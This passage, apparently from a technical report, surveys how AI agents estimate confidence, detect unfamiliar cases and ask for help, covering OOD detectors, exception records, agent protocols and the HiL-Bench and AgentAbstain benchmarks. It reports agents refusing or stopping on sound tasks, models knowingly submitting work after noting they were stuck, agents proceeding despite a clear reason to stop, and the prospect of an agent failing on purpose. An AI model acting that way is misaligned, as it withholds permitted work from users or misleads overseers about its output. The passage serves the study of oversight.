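A developer can also train an agent to make better forecasts. The training methods described earlier reward a model for honest confidence in a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applies the same Brier reward to every step of a task but scores each forecast against the final outcome. The agent does best by stating the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. Scoring against the outcome avoids having to judge whether each step was correct, which is often impossible when a task has several good solutions. The labels require no extra attempts, because the training already has the agent try each task several times and records which attempts succeed. In live training the agent also earns a reward for success, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose and predicting the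 failure.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from the text adventure games ALFWorld and TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The table gives AUROC over all steps of new runs. The baseline predicted success from the step number and output length, without using the model's confidence.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
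| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Confidence before training, with those two factors removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Confidence after training, with those two factors removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training clearly improved the scores, and the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were more than four times as likely as average to belong to a successful run. But the baseline did better in ALFWorld and TextWorld, so much of what the trained scores captured can be predicted from step number and length. Some of the improvement is still real, as the last two rows show. When Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could predict, the trained scores remained informative and the untrained ones were near chance. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they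 rest on only about 20 successful steps.

Before training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, higher than the model's stated confidence reached after training. In the other two environments, stated confidence after training had the higher AUROC. An operator with access to token probabilities has reason to try them before training the model.

The exact form of the reward made little difference to the ranking. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 in WebShop, with overlapping intervals. One version used the absolute error, which encourages exaggerated confidence, as the earlier example showed. AUROC would not reveal that exaggeration.

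#### What the agent learned

Hathidara then trained the agent while it worked in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts.

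The first three steps are the fairest test because attempts have not yet had time to differ in length. Over those steps, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Over whole attempts, its AUROC was above 0.8, and it again beat or matched the trained confidence. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from learning the average success rate. Failed attempts are long, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

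A confidence score can rank steps well because it reflects how easy the task is or because it reflects how well the attempt is going. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which keeps difficulty constant. In the first three steps, AUROC on this comparison was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it. No version of the reward met the standard for improvement Hathidara had set in advance. The gain from training came from better separating easy tasks from hard ones, and it was already present at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions.

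In TextWorld, the same comparison was more encouraging, with AUROC rising by 0.07 over the first three steps. However, the gain disappeared over whole attempts, and Hathidara could not establish that the calibration reward had caused it. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.697 to 0.729 on the pooled measure, but this increase was too small to rule out chance.

An agent trained this way can help a manager decide which tasks to give to a person from the start. But if the agent makes five attempts at one task and a reviewer has time to read only two, its confidence is much less likely to help the reviewer choose the good ones.

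## Detecting that a case is unfamiliar

A confidence score corrected using past outcomes may be unreliable on a new kind of case. A novelty flag is meant to catch such cases by measuring how far an input differs from a reference set of cases that represent the familiar ones. Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different population than the reference set.

### Novelty and low confidence

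*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor measure of whether the input is new. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a photo of an airplane as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence if the photo contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. The classifier can also have low confidence about an ambiguous photo even though it has seen thousands like it.

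The same four combinations occur in the earlier example of an audit agent whose work people have checked for adults' records but never for an infant's.

| | Agent is confident | Agent is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case** | An adult's record with a clear baseline and regular readings. Accept it if it passes the usual threshold, and include it in random audits. | An adult's record with two conflicting baseline readings. Send it to a regular reviewer and point out the conflict. |
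| **Unfamiliar case** | An infant's record, marked 95%. Disregard the score and send the report to a clinician who treats children. | An infant's record with no baseline reading. Give the whole case to the specialist instead of asking for a check of the agent's report. |

A confidence threshold alone would accept the infant's record marked 95%, while a novelty flag alone would miss the adult's record with conflicting readings. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, a 2024 study of medical imaging, gives some evidence that the two signals detect different problems. It found that methods based on a model's internal representation were better at spotting unfamiliar images, while methods based on confidence were better at predicting wrong answers. An operator who replaced confidence with novelty would therefore send reviewers many unfamiliar cases that the agent had handled correctly, and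 miss familiar ones it had got wrong.

### Distance from known cases

The most common detectors measure distance. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. For a text, the simplest approach is to average the activations of all its tokens into one list of numbers, $z$. The operator does this for every case in the reference set, then computes the average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new case is

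$$d^2(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu)$$

Unlike the correctness probes described earlier, this needs no record of which outputs were right.

Suppose the lists contain only two numbers. In the reference set, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One new case is at (2, 2) and another is at (2, −2), so both are a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the average. But $d^2$ is 4.4 for the first and 40 for the second. The two numbers normally rise and fall together, so a case with one high and one low is much stranger than a case with both high. If the reference cases follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them have a $d^2$ below 5.99. If the operator used 5.99 as the threshold, only the case at (2, −2) would be flagged.

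*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this method to classifiers by computing a separate average for each class and measuring the distance to the nearest one. An operator whose agent handles both invoices and contracts has reason to do the same, because with a single average, a strange document halfway between the two groups could look ordinary.

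The nearest-neighbour variant makes no assumption about the shape of the reference set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every list to length 1 and measures the distance from a new case to its $k$-th nearest reference case. To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for each of the $n$ reference cases, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of familiar cases the operator is willing to flag by mistake.

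For example, with 200 reviewed cases, $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 190th smallest distance, say 0.42. If the five reviewed cases nearest to a new one are at distances of 0.18, 0.21, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.51, the operator flags it, because 0.51 exceeds 0.42. A new case can therefore be flagged even if it is very close to one reviewed case, which is sensible if that reviewed case was unusual. The detector has to keep the reference cases and search them for every input. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that this can take a lot of resources with large datasets, whereas the Mahalanobis method only has to store averages and a covariance matrix.

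Both methods depend on a representation that captures how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as new. They measured how well the distance ranked unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The result was only 0.537 because the classifier had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats.

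Even when the representation contains the difference, many irrelevant numbers can obscure it. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, keeping only the most useful directions in the representation improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, Li, Lu and colleagues had to use the unfamiliar images to find those directions. The best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse on others, and an operator rarely knows in advance which new kind of case will come next.

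Averaging over tokens also loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. The paper's method learns several ways of weighting the tokens before combining them, which lets a few unusual tokens count for more.

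### The likelihood of the input

A language model also assigns a probability to any text it reads, but flagging low-probability inputs can be a very unreliable way to detect unfamiliar cases. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) trained image models on photos of common objects such as dogs and trucks, then tested them on photos of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of photo they were trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this as a tendency to assign higher likelihood to data that are "simpler" than the training set.

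*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that ordinary inputs need not be the most probable ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so a person tossing the coin will nearly always see some tails, and 100 heads in a row would be a good reason to check the coin. Similarly, a language model may assign a very high probability to a document that repeats one stock sentence for three pages, even if the document is unlike anything in the operator's files.

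Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

Another remedy is to compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the ratio between the likelihood under a model fine-tuned on the familiar texts and the likelihood under the original model:

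$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A repetitive text is probable under both the fine-tuned model and its original, so taking the ratio of the two probabilities cancels much of its advantage. The remaining difference mostly reflects training on the familiar texts. With Llama 2, the ratio separated familiar from unfamiliar texts almost perfectly when they came from clearly different sources. Most customers of closed services can't use this method because it requires both models and their token probabilities.

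### Inputs far from the reference set and close to it

Detection results depend heavily on how far a study's test inputs are from the reference set. For a news summarizer, a recipe is far from it and an article from a different newspaper is close. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that language models of every size tested detected far inputs nearly perfectly without extra training, but only the 65-billion-parameter model detected close inputs satisfactorily.

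Hofmann and colleagues' results show the same pattern within one experiment. Their summarizer, PEGASUS, was trained on BBC news articles. The table gives AUROC for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 news publications, Reddit posts and casual chats. The last two rows give the share of unfamiliar texts the detector misses when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar articles.

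| | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 publications | Reddit | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Token probabilities of the summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 |
| Missed by Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 64% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Missed by AP-OOD | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

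Mahalanobis distance works very well for flagging chats but is nearly useless for flagging the other newspapers' articles. Suppose 1,000 articles arrive in a day, and 50 of them are unfamiliar because they come from CNN or the Daily Mail. At this threshold, Mahalanobis distance would flag about 48 familiar articles and 4 unfamiliar ones. AP-OOD would flag the same number of familiar articles and 44 of the 50 unfamiliar ones.

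The probabilities of the summary's own words did worse than chance at identifying CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the summarizer tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". This stock sentence probably gets high token probabilities, which may partly explain the result.

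AP-OOD did not have the same large advantage in translation. With an English–French translator, it scored 0.956 on computing texts but only 0.564 on one set of news texts, and at the same threshold it missed 75% of unfamiliar texts on average. Some of these texts may differ little from the translator's training data, and missing those would do little harm. All the models tested were small and specialized, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large general-purpose models to future work.

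Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are likely to be the main problem for a working agent. A clinical audit system will rarely receive text unrelated to medicine, but a hospital may well start treating younger patients or change the units on its laboratory reports. An infant's record has the same fields and much the same vocabulary as an adult's. An operator should therefore test a detector on changes of that size, since a high score on obviously foreign texts is weak evidence that it will detect smaller differences.

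### Internal features for familiar names

Models also seem to represent whether they recognize a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each list of activations into a larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can often work out what each one responds to.

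Researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, "LeBron James" activated a feature for known names, and the invented player "Wilson Brown" activated one for unknown names. They checked this with the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were more active on these titles, although some of the titles may have matched older text.

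These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. When they amplified the known-name feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature works at least partly by reducing the attention that later parts of the model use to retrieve facts about the name.

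Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has a related mechanism. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model can therefore decline a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and answer one about Michael Jordan. But it can also recognize a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the features that would have made the model decline. A novelty flag based on such features would have missed this error too.

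Anyone who builds a flag for unfamiliar cases also has to check that it isn't responding to a simpler feature of the input, such as the length of a name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests a family of Polish language models on famous names, obscure real names and fabricated names. The number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.681 in the smaller models and 0.612 in the larger ones.

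### Asking the model whether a subject is new

Gemma 2 2B, a small model, does not reliably report whether it knows a name, although its internal signal of familiarity has some influence on its answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions beginning "Are you sure you know" about players, films, cities and songs. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Amplifying the known-name feature pushed the answer a little further towards "yes", and amplifying the unknown-name feature pushed it towards "no".

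Larger tests use things that do not exist, because a model can't have real knowledge of them. *PhantomBench* (2026) makes new terms and names by combining words or fragments of real ones, removes any that appear in a web-scale collection of text, and puts the rest into questions of varying difficulty. A model passes by declining to answer. This is narrower than testing whether a model can flag novelty, because a model can decline when a term looks made up and may still fail to recognize that a genuine document is of a new type. The obscure real names in the Bielik study are closer to what an agent meets at work, because the right response to them is to look them up.

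*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates familiarity from truth in another way, by comparing statements about well-known fictional characters and places with statements about newly invented ones. Neither kind of statement is true or false of the real world, but a model has probably read a lot about the well-known characters and places and nothing about the new ones.

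A model's report has another limit that better training would not remove. A large model has almost certainly been trained on medical textbooks about infants, so it could correctly report that the subject is familiar. But the decision to review should depend on whether this hospital has checked the model's work on infants. It never has, and the model lacks that information unless someone puts it in the prompt.

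### What happens to calibrated scores when the cases change

A corrected confidence score is an average over the kinds of case in the record. If $g$ stands for the kind of case, the share of right outputs at stated confidence $c$ is

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c) = \sum_g \Pr(g \mid c)\,\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c, g)$$

Suppose four fifths of the audits marked 90% concern patients treated entirely at one hospital, and 95% of those audits are right. The rest concern patients transferred from elsewhere, whose records are less complete, and 60% of those are right. The correction turns 90% into 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Then the hospital begins to accept more transfers, until they make up three fifths of these audits. The agent is as accurate as before on each kind of audit, but the true figure is now 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, so the corrected score is 14 points too high.

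Separate corrections for the two kinds of patient would have prevented this error, but they would not help with infants, because the record contains no infants to learn a correction from. If only 30% of the infants' audits marked 90% were right, the old data could not show it.

The effect can be large. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state honest probabilities was far less well calibrated on new kinds of question than on the kind it had trained on. Methods that estimate a model's lack of knowledge have this problem too. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) cites Ovadia and colleagues, who found that such estimates can become noticeably worse when the data change, which is when an operator would most want them. The problem is harder for agents because their own actions change what they see next, while classical methods often assume, as Lin and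 colleagues point out, that cases are independent draws from one unchanging population.

It is sensible to treat a flagged case's confidence score as uncorrected, whatever its value, until reviewers have recorded enough outcomes for cases of that kind. A gradual change in the mix of cases may never cause any single case to be flagged, so an operator also has to monitor the queue as a whole.

### Choosing the reference set

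The reference set is obvious for a summarizer trained on BBC articles, but not for a general model. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers keep training data private, that the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count. A text could have appeared once among trillions of words, or in the early phase but not in the later one that taught the model to be an assistant. Researchers therefore have to infer familiarity. PhantomBench's search of a web-scale collection is a reasonable proxy, but a term missing from that collection could still be in a developer's private data.

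The deployment's own reviewed cases are a more useful reference set. "Novel" then means new to this deployment, which is what matters when deciding whether past results apply. An operator can inspect these cases and knows how the agent did on them. The operator can also compute a new case's distance from them with any model that supplies representations, even if the agent runs on a closed service. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) takes a similar approach for systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. Its detectors learn from queries that belong to the collection's subject and flag those that don't.

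If people have reviewed only low-confidence outputs, the reference set will contain few of the agent's ordinary cases, and the detector may flag new ordinary cases as unfamiliar. Random audits add the missing cases. Distance also doesn't measure how well the agent did on similar cases, but with the nearest-neighbour method the operator can easily look that up. If reviewers found errors in four of the five nearest cases, the new case deserves a review even though it is familiar.

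Operators who have examples of unfamiliar cases can use them to improve a detector. AP-OOD's AUROC rose as Hofmann and colleagues gave it more unfamiliar texts during training, but they warn that the detector may misplace the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases if new cases differ in kind from those examples. An easy test is to leave one known type of case, such as all patients on dialysis, out of the reference set and count how many the detector flags.

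An agent can also run into something new halfway through a task. For example, the request may be routine, but a laboratory system may return its results in a new format, which a detector that checks only the request would miss. With the Mahalanobis method, it takes little computation to run the detector on each document and tool result as it arrives, but every additional check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an entirely familiar task with 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of at least one flag, so the operator needs a much stricter threshold for each check than if there were only one.

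## Exception tags, complexity labels and requests for help

A low confidence score or a novelty flag can send a case to a person, who then has to find out what is wrong with it. Suppose three clinical audits each arrive with 60% confidence. In one, the agent couldn't open a file from the hospital that transferred the patient. In another, the request refers to "the scan", but the patient had two. In the third, the laboratory system timed out. A queue sorted by confidence would send all three to the same clinician, even though a records clerk can get the file and whoever ordered the audit knows which scan they meant. The timeout may not need a person, because a second attempt could work.

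An exception tag lets a program route a case before anyone reads it, and the person who receives the case can often answer one question instead of checking a whole report. The tag doesn't replace the score, because two cases with the same tag can differ a lot in how likely the agent is to be wrong.

### Matching the response to the cause

Lin and colleagues argue that a single score is too coarse for agents, because their errors also come from conversations, tools and environments. For example, a model can't use its own knowledge to estimate how unreliable a laboratory service is. The table groups five common causes by the response most likely to resolve each.

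| Cause | Example from an audit | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "The scan", when the patient had two | Clarification | The person who made the request |
| Missing knowledge | No baseline creatinine in the record | Retrieval, then an expert | The agent, then a records clerk or specialist |
| Unreliable tool | The laboratory system returns an empty list | Verification | A program that repeats the query, then a technician |
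| Accumulated error | The agent took the scan time from the wrong record ten steps ago | Rollback to the last sound state | The operator's software, or a person who picks the point |
| Disagreement between agents | Two agents read one chart and reach opposite verdicts | Arbitration | A clinician who sees the evidence from both |

Different causes can look the same at first. An empty list may mean that the patient had no tests or that the query failed. Repeating the query takes almost no effort, so the agent should do so before reporting missing data.

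Rollback only works for actions that the operator can undo, which rules out a message the agent has already sent. Where rollback is possible, restoring a saved copy is probably safer than telling the agent to repair the damage, because the repair can go wrong too. Lin and colleagues warn that an early error is almost impossible to locate from the final output alone, so the operator's software should save the agent's state and log its steps during the work.

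An arbitrator needs to see where the agents' evidence diverged. Arbitration should not be decided by vote, because models can agree and still be wrong, as Kaddour and colleagues' coding models often were.

The table omits lack of permission, a common reason to stop, because it isn't a form of uncertainty. An agent may know exactly how to release a patient's record and still lack permission to do it, so its confidence score could be very high. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian include this case. A checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, the facts are unverified or the agent lacks authority. It then sends the case for clarification, limited verification or handoff.

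### What an exception record contains

With a tag such as "conflicting evidence", the reviewer still has to reopen the chart and look for the conflict. The hypothetical record below includes enough detail for the reviewer to answer and for the agent to continue.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Did the patient develop an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of the CT scan on 3 April? |
| Tag | Conflicting evidence |
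| Evidence | Creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL at a clinic on 12 March and 1.4 mg/dL on admission on 2 April. Highest reading in the 48 hours after the scan: 1.6 mg/dL. Links to all three entries. |
| Already tried | Searched for other readings between the two dates and found none |
| Question | Which reading should count as the baseline? |
| Effect of the answer | With 0.9, the verdict is "yes". With 1.4, it is "no". |
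| Saved state | Steps 1 to 14 complete, no report sent. Resume at step 15 by applying the clinical standard. |
| Send to | Kidney specialist |

Under the usual clinical standard, a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or a rise to 1.5 times the baseline, is an acute kidney injury. A reading of 1.6 is 1.8 times the clinic reading but only 0.2 mg/dL above the admission reading, so whether it counts as an injury depends on the specialist's answer. If both baselines gave the same result, the agent could finish the audit and note the conflict.

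The agent writes this record, so it can be wrong too. Links to the original entries let the specialist catch a misread number, and a free-text reply lets them reject the question if, for example, the scan date is wrong. The saved state should list every action that has already taken effect outside the agent, so that resuming the task doesn't repeat a payment or message.

### How agent protocols represent a waiting task

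Two open standards already include a way for an agent to wait for a person. One of them, A2A (Agent2Agent), covers agents that pass tasks to one another. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent works on a task until the task reaches an interrupted state ("input-required" or "auth-required") or a terminal one ("completed", "cancelled", "rejected" or "failed"). These states distinguish a task that is waiting for an answer from one that has failed or that the agent has declined.

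The Model Context Protocol (2026) connects models to tools and data. Since its version of 28 July 2026, every result has a type, which is "complete" for an ordinary result and "input_required" when a tool needs something more. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange:

1. The client, which is the program on the user's side, asks a server to run a tool.
2. The server finds that it needs more information. It returns an "input_required" result, which can contain both its questions and a string that encodes the saved state.
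3. The client collects the answers and sends the original request again, together with the answers and the unchanged string.
4. The server finishes the job or asks again.

The client keeps the saved state, so the server doesn't have to store anything between the two requests. But a client could alter the string, so the server must check its integrity if tampering could do more than make the request fail. The specification also recommends tying the string to one user and one request and giving it a short expiry. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) adds two ways of asking the user: a form for structured answers, and a link to an outside page for sensitive information that must not pass through the client.

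A short expiry suits a user at the screen. If a case may wait overnight for a specialist, the operator will probably need a separate, longer-lived store for the saved state. The recommended checks also don't stop a client from using the same state twice. A server that handles payments has to enforce single use itself, or a repeated reply could trigger a second payment.

Neither "input-required" nor "auth-required" distinguishes an ambiguous request from conflicting evidence. An operator who wants to send those cases to different people has to add a more specific tag to the request for help.

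### Tags from fixed rules and tags from the model

A fixed rule raises a tag whenever a condition holds, such as a tool error, an empty required field or a payment above a limit. Anyone can read the rule, and it works the same way every time. But it covers only what its designer anticipated, and it may raise tags far too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Such prompts do little to direct attention to dangerous commands.

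The model can choose a tag itself when the reason depends on the meaning of the case. For example, an agent reading a patient's chart might notice that a request about "the scan" is ambiguous because the patient had two, which no ordinary rule would catch. The operator can give the agent a short list of tags, plus "other", and have reviewers correct the wrong ones. Those corrections measure how accurate the tags are on the cases the agent raised, but they don't reveal the cases where it should have stopped and didn't. Two benchmarks from 2026 contain planted reasons to stop, so evaluators can count the ones an agent misses.

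### HiL-Bench: asking about planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks and removed or obscured facts that the agent needs. They call these gaps blockers. There are 1,131 in total, usually three to five per task:

- **Missing information (42%).** A query asks for "quick pit stops" without defining how quick.
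- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A query asks for "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that boundary differently.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A query asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models could solve at most 5% of the time without asking for the missing facts, so a lucky guess rarely works. At least one model also had to solve them close to 90% of the time when given every missing fact.

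The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague, a second language model (Llama 3.3 70B) that compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing fact if the question matches a blocker and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

Most of the gaps become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers when it had the description of a database task but no access to the database, and 61% when it had access. An operator who invites questions only at the start of a task will therefore miss many of the important ones.

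#### The score and the results

The benchmark scores an agent's questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that match a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

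The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, both when it had all the facts and when it could ask for them.

| Model and domain | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
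| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

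Part of the large drop in solved tasks comes from the test's design, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it finds each one 61% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all four in a task on only 14% of attempts. The drop would be smaller in the many real tasks that have a single blocker. Recall, the share of blockers an agent finds, is the better guide for an operator, but it is also poor, since no model found even 40% of the blockers in the software tasks.

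Precision may be somewhat too strict a measure, because the simulated colleague rejects any question that isn't on its list, including some that a human colleague might think sensible.

#### Three ways of failing to get help

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without detecting that information was missing. In 73% to 93% of their tool failures on database tasks, they chose the right tool but used the wrong settings. Giving them a way to ask for help barely changed this, because they were rarely uncertain.

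Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but failed to act on it. In 45% of the failures classed under "alignment", it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, poorly aimed questions on database tasks, which explains its high recall and low precision there. It did use the answers, though, and left fewer database tasks unfinished when it could ask, but this benefit disappeared on software tasks.

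These patterns need different remedies. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it is stuck, a simple check on that text could hold the output for review. A required format for questions, like the record above, might help an agent that asks too broadly. Neither would help with an agent that has no doubts. That agent needs checks that don't depend on its own judgment, such as fixed rules and random audits.

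#### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that matched a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

These numbers determine how willing the agent should be to ask. Let $p$ be the chance that a question matches a blocker. Ignoring the final reward, a question is worth asking if $0.3p > 0.1(1-p)$, or $p > 25\%$. In a task with four blockers, each one found also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. At that point, the agent asks five or six wasted questions for each useful one. An operator whose experts have little time would want a larger penalty for wasted questions.

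Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved on held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. That is plausible, but each domain had only 30 held-out tasks. Both domains also used the same kinds of planted gap and the same simulated colleague, so some of the transfer could come from learning how this benchmark works.

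### AgentAbstain: stopping before an action

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent works without interrupting anyone when nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain to test both that and whether an agent stops when it should. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should complete one version, and the other has a single change that gives it a reason to stop. For example, in one task an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the changed version, the registry lists the approved version as 2025.

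An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one version and stops in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. A refusal and a request for clarification both count as stopping, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent picks the better of the two.

The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and 65.4% of those where it should have stopped, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively.

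That difference matters more in ordinary work, where most tasks are sound. Suppose the agent should stop on 50 of an operator's 1,000 tasks. At these rates, Gemini would wrongly go on or fail to raise a clear objection in about 17 of those cases, compared with 10 or 11 for Opus. But Opus would fail about 223 of the 950 sound tasks, compared with about 90 for Gemini. Opus is the better choice only if a missed stop does more than about 20 times as much harm as a failed sound task.

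#### Which reasons the agents missed

The agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool, with an average pair score of 67%, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, with 28%. When the instructions were contradictory, agents stopped on only 41% of tasks, although they completed 90% of the sound versions.

Fixed rules can catch many tool failures, which were also among the easier cases for the models. Contradictions between documents are harder for both rules and models, so an operator who relies on model-chosen tags should expect to miss many of them. It would be sensible for random audits to look for them specifically.

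More information would often not have helped. In 74% of failures on tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, the agent had already received that reason in a tool result and went ahead anyway. Agents were also about as likely to refuse when a task involved actions that would change something (63.0% of runs) as when it only required a report (62.0%).

#### What happened when agents failed to stop

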